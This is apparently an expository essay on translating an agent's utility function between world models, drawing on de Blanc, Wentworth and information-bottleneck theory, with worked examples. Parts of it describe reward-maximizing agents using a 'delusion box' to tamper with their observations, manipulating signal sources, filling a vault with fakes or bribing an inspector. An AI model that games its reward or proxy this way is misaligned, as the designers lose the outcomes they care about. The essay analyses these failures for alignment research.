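# What a Minimal Sufficient Statistic Should Predict When Values Are Translated Between World Models

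## Carrying a utility function from one world model to another

In decision theory, an agent is a person or thing that chooses actions to reach a goal. To choose well, it needs a *world model*, also called an ontology, which is the set of states and variables it uses to describe its environment and predict what will happen. A *state* is one complete way the environment could be, as the model describes it. Some of the model's variables are *observables*, which the agent observes directly through its senses or instruments. Most are *latent variables*, which the agent has to infer. For someone reading a thermometer, the number on it is an observable and the temperature of the air is a latent variable.

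A *utility function* expresses the agent's goal as a number for each state, higher for the states it prefers. An agent that is unsure which state will come about weighs each utility by the probability of the state given an action, and takes the action $a$ with the largest sum:

$$\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s).$$

The inputs to $U$ are states of one model. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, it has no utilities for the new model's states. *Utility translation* is the task of assigning utilities to those states based on $U$.

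Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Because its model defines temperature by the motion of atoms, its utility function is a function of that motion. The agent then adopts a quantum-mechanical model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. It can now predict its environment better, but it has no defined way to determine which outcomes it prefers.

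A utility function can be hard to carry over to a new world model even when the goal is precisely defined. The LessWrong article on *ontology identification* uses the example of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic but not nuclear physics, and build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer, with unpredictable effects on ours.

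A sensible person in the same position would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. The article calls this step utility rebinding and has no formula for it. Whoever translates the function sometimes also has to settle a question of value that the original left open. For example, carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old model had no neutrons, so the old utility function doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

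People's values mostly survive such changes. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest this is because everything people value seems to belong to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so physicists can rewrite the lowest level without affecting anyone's values. They add in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens when the high level shifts radically. An artificial agent that learns its own high-level concepts could face such a shift.

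A designer could avoid translation by defining utility only on sequences of percepts (sensory inputs), since an agent's sensors may stay the same when its theories change. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which maximizes the values arriving on a reward channel, works like this. De Blanc rejects this option because the builders of an agent care about the changes it makes in its environment, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for those changes. If the information about what is wanted sits in an external system that produces the signal, the agent may manipulate that system. De Blanc would rather put the information into the utility function itself.

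Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, takes the same side and describes how the manipulation would work. He borrows the delusion box from Ring and Orseau, a device with which an agent can alter its own observations before they reach it. An agent that maximizes a reward signal gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step if it uses the box and less than 1 on average if it does not, so it uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. (Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments fall short of complete proofs.) He contrasts this agent with his own concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. Because their happiness is one of his motives and he evaluates it from his mental model rather than from what he currently sees or hears, he wants to avoid delusions about them. He proposes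 that the agent infer a model of its environment and compute utility from that model.

Hibbard demonstrates the remedy on two small examples and does not claim a general proof. He acknowledges that the designer must write specifications for things such as people before the agent has learned its model, and that those specifications may match nothing in the model it eventually learns. Utilities on percepts need no translation when the model changes, but they reward the wrong thing. Defining utilities on latent variables can correct this, but it brings back the translation problem.

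### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's procedure applies to *finite state models*, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each time step, the model receives the agent's action, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the old state, and then outputs a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model with $n$ states consists of an $n \times n$ matrix $T^x$ of transition probabilities for each action $x$, and one matrix $A$ with the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has an old model $O_0$, on which $U$ is defined, and a new model $O_1$, which it now believes to be more accurate. Both models use the same actions and sensor readings.

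The translation runs backwards, from new states to old. De Blanc looks for a stochastic map $\phi$ that takes each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over the states of $O_0$. The composition $U \circ \phi$ is then a utility function on the new model. A new state $s'$ gets the average utility of the old states that it maps to:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s') = \sum_{s \in O_0} \phi(s \mid s')\, U(s).$$

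The translation now depends on the choice of $\phi$. De Blanc asks that this choice depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic (identical up to relabelling), $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be one. He expects the models to be nearly isomorphic in most cases, since two models of the same reality should resemble it and therefore each other.

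To turn this into something a computer can minimize, he introduces a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse of $\phi$. He then borrows the notion of *bisimulation* from computer science, which means that each model can simulate the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one with $\phi$, applying action $x$ there, and translating the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should also agree after translation.

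"Close" needs a measure, and de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two coincide and large when $q$ gives little probability to things that are likely under $p$. He applies it to matrices column by column and adds up the results. The two maps are those that minimize

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).$$

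(The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's prose. His displayed formula has an extra factor in each, with which the matrices no longer fit together.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors distinguish only the left end, the right end and "neither". The right-hand end has utility 1, and the other cells have utility 0. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right-hand end, although de Blanc allows that one might, a little less plausibly, tell it to stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

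A simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, found several local optima. The best of ten runs produced the following map.

| Cell in the new model, from the left | Old cells it maps to, with probabilities | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 (1) | 0 |
| 2 | cell 2 (1) | 0 |
| 3 | cell 2 (0.503), cell 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | cell 3 (1) | 0 |
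| 5 | cell 4 (1) | 1 |

The right-hand end keeps utility 1 and no other cell gets any, as intuition suggests. De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That is true for the end cells but overstated for the new middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise lands mostly on one of its neighbours. This does no harm here because the agent does not care about the middle of the corridor. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four old cells, the same map would have given utility 1 to the fourth new cell and about a half to the third, and it is much less clear whether the agent would have wanted that.

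The corridor is also an easy case because the cell that matters has its own sensor reading. Another agent might want a sealed box to contain a diamond. Its model has two states, diamond and no diamond. No action opens the box or changes its contents, and the sensors read the same in both states. Suppose this agent is given a new model with exactly the same structure. The map that matches diamond with diamond has a divergence of zero, but so does the map that swaps the two states, and under the swapped map the agent prefers an empty box. De Blanc's criterion cannot distinguish between the maps because it includes only transitions and sensor readings, not utility, and his requirement that labels be irrelevant rules out matching the states by their labels.

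De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is computationally intractable for large models. He intends it as a starting point for work on the subject, and one question he leaves to others is how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### The pointers problem

In de Blanc's setting, a single agent changes its world model. Translation is equally necessary when one party's values must guide another party with a different model, as when an AI system acts for a person. John Wentworth described this version of the problem in his essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

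Suppose an AI tries to learn what a person values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Two of the worlds are similar, except that in one a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person would much prefer the world without the genocide, but nobody can inspect a whole world and the pictures don't happen to show the killing, so the person ranks the two about equally. Perhaps a few pictures from another world do show mass graves, most likely in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may learn from these rankings that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

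Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own world models. People care about things they infer from sense data, such as trees, cars and other people, and they care how these things really are, not only how they estimate them to be. Someone may hope, for example, that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Better data would not always help, because values can depend on differences between things that look identical, such as whether a smiling person is happy. The inputs to people's values can hardly be complete physical descriptions of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some latent variables also refer to nothing real, so it is unclear what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

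The problem is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to identify which ones do. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits that model's false predictions, but if it uses its own, the quantities on which the person's utility depends may be undefined. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures does not solve this, because they cannot foresee all the consequences of an action. The action may also not fit into their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern model.

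A reviewer's comment below the essay points out that this is close to de Blanc's problem and suggests a solution of the same form. The reviewer would fix one loosely specified model in which the rewards make sense, admit only hypotheses about the world that come with a map back to that model, and compose the reward with the map. This would define utility for every admissible hypothesis but, as the reviewer acknowledges, it leaves open what to expect when two hypotheses agree on every observation.

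### What should the summary predict?

Two agents can predict the same data equally well with differently structured models. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a long series of numbers. Alice explains them as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large neural network that need not contain anything resembling a die. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent can still be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other's.

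Their result suggests an alternative to de Blanc's method of matching states with states. One could compress both models to a summary that they share because both need it to make some prediction, and attach utility to that summary. One would use the old model to assign a utility to each value of the summary, then compute the summary for each state of the new model and look up its utility. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it predicts the chosen quantity as well as the full data do, and minimal if it is the coarsest summary that does so. This coarseness might let two very different models share a summary, but it is also a danger, because any two states with the same summary receive the same utility, even if the person whose values are being translated cared about the difference between them.

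There are three candidates for what the summary should predict. The first is all future observations, meaning everything the agent's sensors would ever register, whatever it does. The second is reward, the numerical score that a designer or an environment gives the agent for how well it is doing. The third is human evaluative judgment, the verdicts people give when asked how good an outcome is.

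## Theory: a minimal statistic exists only relative to a target

Someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times, writes down every result and wants to predict the next toss. She can keep only the number of heads, because the order doesn't affect her prediction. But if she wants to know how the seventh toss came out, the number of heads is not enough.

To state this exactly, let $X$ be the full data and $Y$ the *target*, the random variable that the summary has to predict. In utility translation, $X$ is the state of a world model. A *statistic* is a function of the data, $T = t(X)$. It is *sufficient* for $Y$ if, for every $x$ that can occur,

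$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid T = t(x)).$$

Someone who knows $T$ would not change her probabilities for $Y$ if she learned the rest of $X$.

Sufficiency has an equivalent condition in information theory. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces that uncertainty. A statistic $T$ is sufficient exactly when $I(T;Y) = I(X;Y)$. This theorem appears in Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei's (2019) survey, *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*.

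The full data are always sufficient, so sufficiency alone requires no compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) gives the standard definition of the coarsest sufficient statistic, which is called *minimal* because it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads together with the result of the first toss is sufficient for predicting the next toss. It is not minimal, because the number of heads alone is also sufficient and does not determine the first result. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) describes a minimal sufficient statistic as one that contains everything the data reveal about $Y$ and loses some of that under any irreversible processing.

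### Which states merge

A simple rule produces the minimal statistic. Put two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same cell exactly when

$$P(Y \mid x) = P(Y \mid x'),$$

and let the statistic report only the cell. The states in a cell then *merge*: they have the same value of the statistic, so nothing computed from it can tell them apart.

This statistic is sufficient because all the states in a cell give the same prediction, so knowing the cell is enough to make it. To see that it is minimal, take any other sufficient statistic $S$ and suppose it has the same value $s$ for $x$ and $x'$. Since $S$ is sufficient, both states give the prediction $P(Y \mid S = s)$, so they are in the same cell. The value of $S$ therefore determines the cell.

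Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, states the result without assuming a finite set of states. The conditional distribution $P(Y \mid x)$ is a sufficient statistic, and every other sufficient statistic determines it (with exceptions of probability zero). Researchers in other fields have found the same construction independently. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, arrive at the same cells from the study of complex processes and show that no other partition that predicts equally well has lower entropy. They also point out that the philosopher Wesley Salmon described essentially the same partition in the 1970s, while trying to explain what causation is. Reinforcement learning researchers use related rules, which they call state abstraction.

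$P(Y \mid x)$ is useful for translation because it doesn't depend on how either model labels its states. It is a probability distribution over the target $Y$, so any model that predicts $Y$ can supply one. If a state of the old model and a state of the new model give the same distribution over $Y$, they have the same summary, even if one model describes atoms and the other quantum fields.

The rule depends only on the target, though, not on the utility function. Armstrong writes that a claim that a summary is sufficient is incomplete until one names the variable it is sufficient for, and that one has to check sufficiency again for each new variable.

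### A test for whether a utility survives

Let $u(x) = E[U \mid x]$ be the expected utility in state $x$. If the state settles everything that matters, this is simply the utility of $x$. The expectation is there for models whose states leave something open. A translation through the summary must give each cell $t$ a single number, and the natural choice is the average over the states in the cell, weighted by how probable they are:

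$$\hat U(t) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid t)\, u(x).$$

Translation preserves the utility exactly when $u$ is constant within every cell. In that case, the average equals each state's original value. If a cell contains two states with different expected utilities, no single number can equal both, whatever averaging method is used.

When the state determines the utility, this test amounts to checking whether the summary is sufficient for the utility as well as for the target. Armstrong proves more generally that a summary is exactly sufficient for a quantity determined by the data if and only if that quantity has the same value for all data with the same summary. When the state leaves the utility uncertain, the test is weaker than sufficiency. Suppose one state gives a utility of 0.5 for certain and another gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A statistic that is sufficient for $U$ has to separate the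 two states, but an agent that maximizes expected utility loses no expected utility if the statistic merges them.

Statisticians draw the same distinction in *sufficient dimension reduction*, where they look for a few linear combinations of many predictors that still predict a response. The central subspace is the smallest set of combinations that preserves the response's whole distribution, and the central mean subspace is the smallest set that preserves its average. For a single response, preserving the average generally takes fewer combinations, as *Sufficient Dimesion Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (2026) notes. *Sufficient dimension reduction based on an ensemble of minimum average variance estimators* (2012) explains that preserving the averages of a rich enough family of functions of the response preserves its whole distribution. So a designer who knows the utility function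 needs to preserve only its average, but a summary that would serve any utility function of $Y$ must preserve the full distribution.

Armstrong observes that a sufficient statistic is equivalent to the data in the statistician David Blackwell's sense, which means that the two are worth the same in every decision problem about the target $Y$. This guarantee does not cover decisions whose payoff depends on something other than $Y$, and in utility translation the payoff is $U$.

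### The vault

A vault holds a genuine diamond, a convincing fake or nothing. Whenever there is something in it, the wall behind is either red or blue. The agent's old model has five states, with these probabilities and utilities:

| State | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine diamond, red wall | 0.40 | 1 |
| Genuine diamond, blue wall | 0.40 | 1 |
| Fake, red wall | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fake, blue wall | 0.05 | 0 |
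| Nothing | 0.10 | 0 |

Suppose first that the target is the image from a camera in the vault. The fake is good enough that the camera cannot tell it from a diamond, so there are three possible images: a diamond in front of a red wall, a diamond in front of a blue wall, and an empty vault. Each state determines its image with certainty, so two states merge exactly when they produce the same image. The genuine diamond and the fake merge in front of the red wall, with a total probability of 0.45, and they merge in front of the blue wall with the same probability. The empty vault has a cell to itself. The entropy of the statistic is

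$$-2(0.45 \log_2 0.45) - 0.10 \log_2 0.10 = 1.369 \text{ bits}.$$

For comparison, the entropy of the full state is 1.822 bits.

The second target is a reward that the designer gives whenever a diamond is visible on the camera. Wall colour does not affect the reward, so all four states with something in the vault merge into one cell with probability 0.90, and the entropy falls to 0.469 bits.

The third is the report of an inspector who opens the vault, tests the stone and says whether there is a genuine diamond. In this example the inspector never makes a mistake. The two genuine states form one cell, with probability 0.80. The two fakes and the empty vault all produce the same report, so they form the other cell, with probability 0.20. The entropy is 0.722 bits.

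In each of the camera's two diamond cells, the genuine diamond has 0.40 of the 0.45, so the cell's average utility is $0.40/0.45 = 0.889$. The reward's diamond cell has the same average, $0.80/0.90$.

| Target | Cells | Entropy (bits) | Utility of the genuine diamond | Utility of the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | genuine or fake, red wall; genuine or fake, blue wall; nothing | 1.369 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
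| Reward for a visible diamond | genuine or fake, either wall; nothing | 0.469 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Inspector's report | genuine, either wall; fake or nothing | 0.722 | 1 | 0 |

The inspector's report passes the test, but the camera image and the reward fail because each has a cell that contains both states with utility 1 and states with utility 0. The amount of information in a statistic does not predict whether it passes. The camera image contains nearly twice as many bits as the inspector's report, but 0.9 of those bits concern the colour of the wall, which does not affect utility.

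The inspector's report passes for this utility function but might not for another. Suppose the owner would rather have an empty vault than a fake, and gives the fake a utility of −1. The report hasn't changed, so the fakes and the empty vault still share a cell. Both get a translated utility of −0.5, and the owner's preference for the empty vault is lost.

### When a policy makes fakes common

The translated utility of 0.889 is too high for a fake and too low for a genuine diamond. These errors cancel on average as long as the vault's contents follow the old probabilities. The true expected utility is 0.80, and the translated one is $0.90 \times 0.889$, which is also 0.80.

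But the agent will use the translated function to choose between actions, and its actions can change the probabilities. Suppose it considers a policy under which the vault holds a genuine diamond with probability 0.10, a fake with probability 0.80 and nothing with probability 0.10. A diamond is visible as often as before, and the translated function still gives the diamond cell a value of 0.889, calculated from the old probabilities, so the translated expected utility is still 0.80. But the true average within the cell has fallen to $0.10/0.90 = 0.111$, and the true expected utility is 0.10.

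The agent is therefore indifferent between a policy that yields mostly diamonds and one that yields mostly fakes. It would prefer to place a fake in the vault every time. The vault would then never be empty, and the translated utility would rise to 0.889 while the true utility fell to zero.

Recalculating the average for each policy the agent considers would give the right answer, but the agent would need the utilities of the individual states to do it. It has these in the old model, but the translation was supposed to provide them for the new model and has provided only one number per cell.

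A utility that passes the test does not have this weakness. If every state in a cell has the same utility, the average is the same however a policy redistributes probability among them. Under the inspector's report the translated expected utility of the second policy is 0.10, as it should be. (This assumes that the policy changes only how often each state occurs. If the agent bribes the inspector, the report no longer has the same relation to the state.)

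### Approximate summaries

Exact minimal statistics are often of little practical use. In a detailed world model, two states rarely give exactly the same probabilities for everything in the target, so hardly any states merge. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy mention a related difficulty in classical statistics, where the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size unless the distributions form an exponential family.

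The *information bottleneck* relaxes the requirement. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, motivate it with recorded speech. A transcript takes up far less space than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words. If one wants to know who is speaking, the relevant features of the recording are different. They let the second variable determine which features are relevant, and look for a summary $T$ that minimizes

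$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the amount of information the summary contains about the data, and the second is the amount it contains about the target. As Shalizi and Crutchfield explain, the method gives up $1/\beta$ bits of information about the target to make the summary one bit simpler. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the minimal sufficient statistic. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, a summary that contains no information is optimal.

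At values in between, the method differs from exact merging in two ways. It allows the summary to lose some information about the target, and it allows the assignment of states to summary values to be random. The optimal assignment satisfies

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)} \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid t)\,]\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used to compare models, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A state tends to go to summary values whose predictions resemble its own. It also tends to go to values that are common, because of the factor $p(t)$.

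The exact rule compares $P(Y \mid x)$ with $P(Y \mid x')$ regardless of how often either state occurs, but the bottleneck measures average information, to which a rare state contributes very little. Suppose that fakes in the vault have a total probability of only 0.001 and genuine diamonds 0.899. A summary that merges fakes with genuine diamonds, and separates only the empty vault, still contains about 98 percent of the information in the inspector's report (0.461 of 0.472 bits), so a designer who asked for 95 percent would accept it. Even a target that passes the test can therefore fail once the summary is approximate. The rarity of fakes is poor protection, because the agent can make them common, as the policy in the previous example shows.

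Armstrong proves that an optimal approximate summary never keeps a distinction that the exact one drops. At every value of $\beta$, an optimal bottleneck encodes all states with the same exact statistic in the same way, because any information about the differences between them adds to the first term of the objective and nothing to the second. In the vault, when the target is the reward, a record of whether a visible diamond is genuine would take 0.453 bits and would not improve the prediction of the reward. Pressure to compress therefore removes this information, which the utility function needs.

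The vault is an unusual case for the bottleneck because each of the three targets is a deterministic function of the state. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that varying $\beta$ then does not trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction. The best summary is empty for any $\beta$ below 1 and reproduces the target in full for any $\beta$ above 1. Partial summaries are optimal only when $\beta$ is exactly 1, where they all tie. The same problem arises approximately when the target is nearly deterministic. A designer who wants a partial summary can set the required amount of information directly, as the designer with the 95 percent threshold did, or change the objective. Kolchinsky and Tracey propose squaring the first term, $I(X;T)$, so that varying $\beta$ recovers the whole trade-off.

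Cvitkovic and Koliander note that minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent to the corresponding optimization of mutual information only for discrete variables. If $X$ is continuous, the mutual information between $X$ and any continuous, non-constant function of it is infinite, so minimizing it cannot distinguish between such functions. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, object that mutual information does not account for who will use the summary, which may contain information that a simple predictor, such as a linear classifier, cannot extract. They define sufficiency and minimality relative to a chosen family of predictors, so the statistic depends on that family as well as on the target.

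### Two targets at once

If one target loses a distinction, a designer might add a second, either by computing the minimal statistic for each target separately and keeping both, or by treating the pair $(Y_1, Y_2)$ as a single target. Two states that give the same joint distribution also give the same distribution for each variable, so the minimal statistic for the pair is always at least as fine as the two separate statistics combined, and it is sometimes finer.

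An example world has two fair coins and two equally likely states, linked and unlinked. The coins always land the same way up in the linked state and land independently in the unlinked state.

| | Both heads | Both tails | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unlinked | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each coin comes up heads half the time in either state, so the minimal statistic for predicting one coin alone merges the two states. Both of these statistics are constants, and combining them still gives no information about the state. But the joint distribution of the coins differs between the states, so the minimal statistic for the pair separates them. A single toss of both coins provides 0.311 bits of information about the state, while a toss of either coin alone provides none. If someone's utility depends on whether the coins are linked, it can be computed from the statistic for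 the pair but not from the two separate statistics.

*Separable and transitive graphoids* (2013) has a closely related example, in which the parity of two independent fair coins (whether they match) is independent of each coin but not of the two together. This violates a rule that probability theorists call *composition*, which corresponds to the normal expectation that something unrelated to each part of a body of knowledge is unrelated to the whole. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) treats composition as an assumption that is important in statistical modelling but does not always hold.

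The separate statistics are enough when the two targets are independent given the state, since the joint distribution is then the product of the separate ones. This includes the case where the state determines at least one target, as it does in the vault. The separate statistics can be insufficient only when both targets are uncertain given the state and the state affects how they vary together. This can easily happen with a long run of future observations. A summary that correctly predicts each camera image separately may still omit how one image depends on another, so the target has to be the whole sequence.

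## Theory: predicting all future observations

All future observations are the broadest of the three targets. A designer can choose this target without first working out what people value, because nobody has to judge outcomes. The proposal still differs from defining utility on percepts, because the observations determine only which states merge, and the utilities come from the old world model.

Predicting all future observations also covers every narrower target that can be computed from those observations. If two states give the same probabilities for the whole future sequence, they give the same probabilities for any function of it, such as the number of days on which a camera shows a flood. A designer who doesn't yet know which observable features matter can keep all of them and decide later. Translation preserves any utility whose expected value depends only on the predictions for future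 observations.

### Causal states

Physicists who study complex systems apply the rule for merging states to streams of observations. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, split such a stream at the present into a past and a future. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* exactly when each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) uses the same definition to describe structure in rows of interacting spins.

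Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once a second. After a red flash, the next is always green, and after a green flash, the two colours are equally likely. Only the last colour helps predict the next ones, so the infinitely many possible pasts fall into two causal states, "last flash red", with probability 1/3, and "last flash green", with probability 2/3. The entropy of the causal states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the *statistical complexity* of the process, is 0.918 bits.

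The causal states are sufficient and minimal, like any statistic built by this rule. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that they are unique, meaning that any equally good predictor with the same entropy partitions pasts in the same way, except for pasts with zero probability.

This optimality holds for predicting futures of every length. Two pasts might give the same probabilities for the next ten observations but different probabilities for the eleventh. If a designer asks for only ten steps, the resulting summary is simpler because it merges the two pasts. The time horizon is therefore part of the target, and a short horizon can lose distinctions that appear only later.

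The proofs assume discrete observations, exact knowledge of their probabilities, and a process whose statistics don't change over time. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore replace the last assumption with a weaker one, that a given past leads to the same predictions whenever it occurs. But they consider an observer that only watches, not an agent that also acts.

### Tests the agent could perform

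*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) includes actions and represents a system's state by predictions about *tests*. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "scratch the stone and see no mark", and its probability is the chance of making those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *core set* is a collection of tests whose probabilities are enough to calculate those of all other tests. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) describes the predictions for a core set as a sufficient statistic for the predictions of all tests.

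A core set can be surprisingly small. Littman and colleagues compare their representation with the standard model of hidden states, actions and observations, which is close to de Blanc's. They show that the number of predictions never has to exceed the number of hidden states in the smallest such model. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, set out the algebra behind this. After a history $h$, the probability of a test $q$ is

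$$P(q \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(q \mid s).$$

If there are $n$ hidden states, each test $q$ has a list of $n$ probabilities $P(q \mid s)$, one for each state $s$. At most $n$ of these lists can be linearly independent. A largest possible set of tests with linearly independent lists is a core set. Every other test's list is a weighted sum of the core tests' lists, and applying the same weights to the core tests' probabilities gives that test's probability.

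Predictive states depend on everything the agent could find out, not only what it actually will find out. A fake that looks perfect on the vault's camera has a different predictive state from a real diamond if the agent could scratch the stone, even if it never does.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an approximate version, which merges two histories if their predictions for every core test differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This rule compares predictions regardless of how often each history occurs, so rare states count as much as common ones, unlike in the information bottleneck.

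This target always merges states that lead to the same observations whatever the agent does. In a task that Baisero and Amato analyse, an agent earns rewards for picking up a load at one end of a corridor and dropping it at the other. None of its observations depend on whether it has the load, so its predictive state cannot represent the reward accurately.

### Two models of one lamp

Two agents can agree on all observations even if their latent variables don't correspond. Suppose Alice's model of the lamp has one latent variable, the colour of the last flash. Bob believes that a mechanism in the lamp picks each colour one step ahead, so his latent variable is the colour of the next flash. The two models assign the same probability to every sequence of flashes. But neither latent determines the other, because either colour can precede or follow green.

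Suppose that Alice's utility is 1 if the last flash was red and 0 if it was green. Matching states by their predictions pairs her "last flash red" with Bob's "next flash green", since both predict green with certainty. This gives Bob's state a utility of 1, even though half of the green flashes follow another green one, in which case Alice's utility is 0. Bob's other state, "next flash red", matches nothing in Alice's model. In the lamp example, Bob could avoid this by remembering the last flash, but people also value latent variables that nobody has observed or recorded.

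### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use. They consider two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which will usually be parts of the world separated in space or time. Alice and Bob give the same joint probabilities for this pair, though they may disagree about other things. Each agent's latent must also account for the whole connection between the two observables. A latent $\Lambda$ does this if it satisfies *mediation*:

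$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The bias of a die mediates between two rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the other.

The other condition is *redundancy*. A latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

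For example, several small patches of a bicycle photograph may each show the colour of the frame. A *natural latent* is a latent that satisfies both conditions.

The temperature of a gas nearly satisfies both conditions, redundancy and mediation. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, two well-separated portions each contain so many molecules that either one gives a precise estimate of the temperature. The two estimates agree, so the temperature is nearly redundant. It also nearly mediates between the portions, because molecular motion is chaotic. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion from the exact positions and speeds of those in the other.

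The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. When the conditions hold exactly, the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the mediator $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But both of these equal the redundant latent $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself given $\Lambda$. This is possible only if each value of $\Lambda$ allows a single value of $\Lambda'$.

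If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines hers, which gives the guarantee. For example, Bob might explain the link between the two portions of gas by the complete motion of every molecule between them and have no concept of temperature, but the temperature would still be a function of his latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the condition on Alice's latent cannot be weakened, because Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent. Once $X_1$ is fixed, it is independent of $X_2$, so it counts as a mediator. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$ alone. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ alone too, which makes it redundant. In the lamp example, Bob makes the second choice by using the next observation as his latent, and Alice's latent fails because the future flashes do not reveal the last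 one.

This proof assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, and the guarantee implies only that it satisfies redundancy. Without the mediation assumption, a constant would qualify, since every latent determines a constant. A utility function doesn't have to explain how the observables are connected, so redundancy is the condition that matters for translation. A utility is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent exactly when either observable alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent, where one exists, contains all redundant information. The utilities guaranteed to translate are then exactly the functions of the natural latent, such as one that depends on whether the gas is above 50°C.

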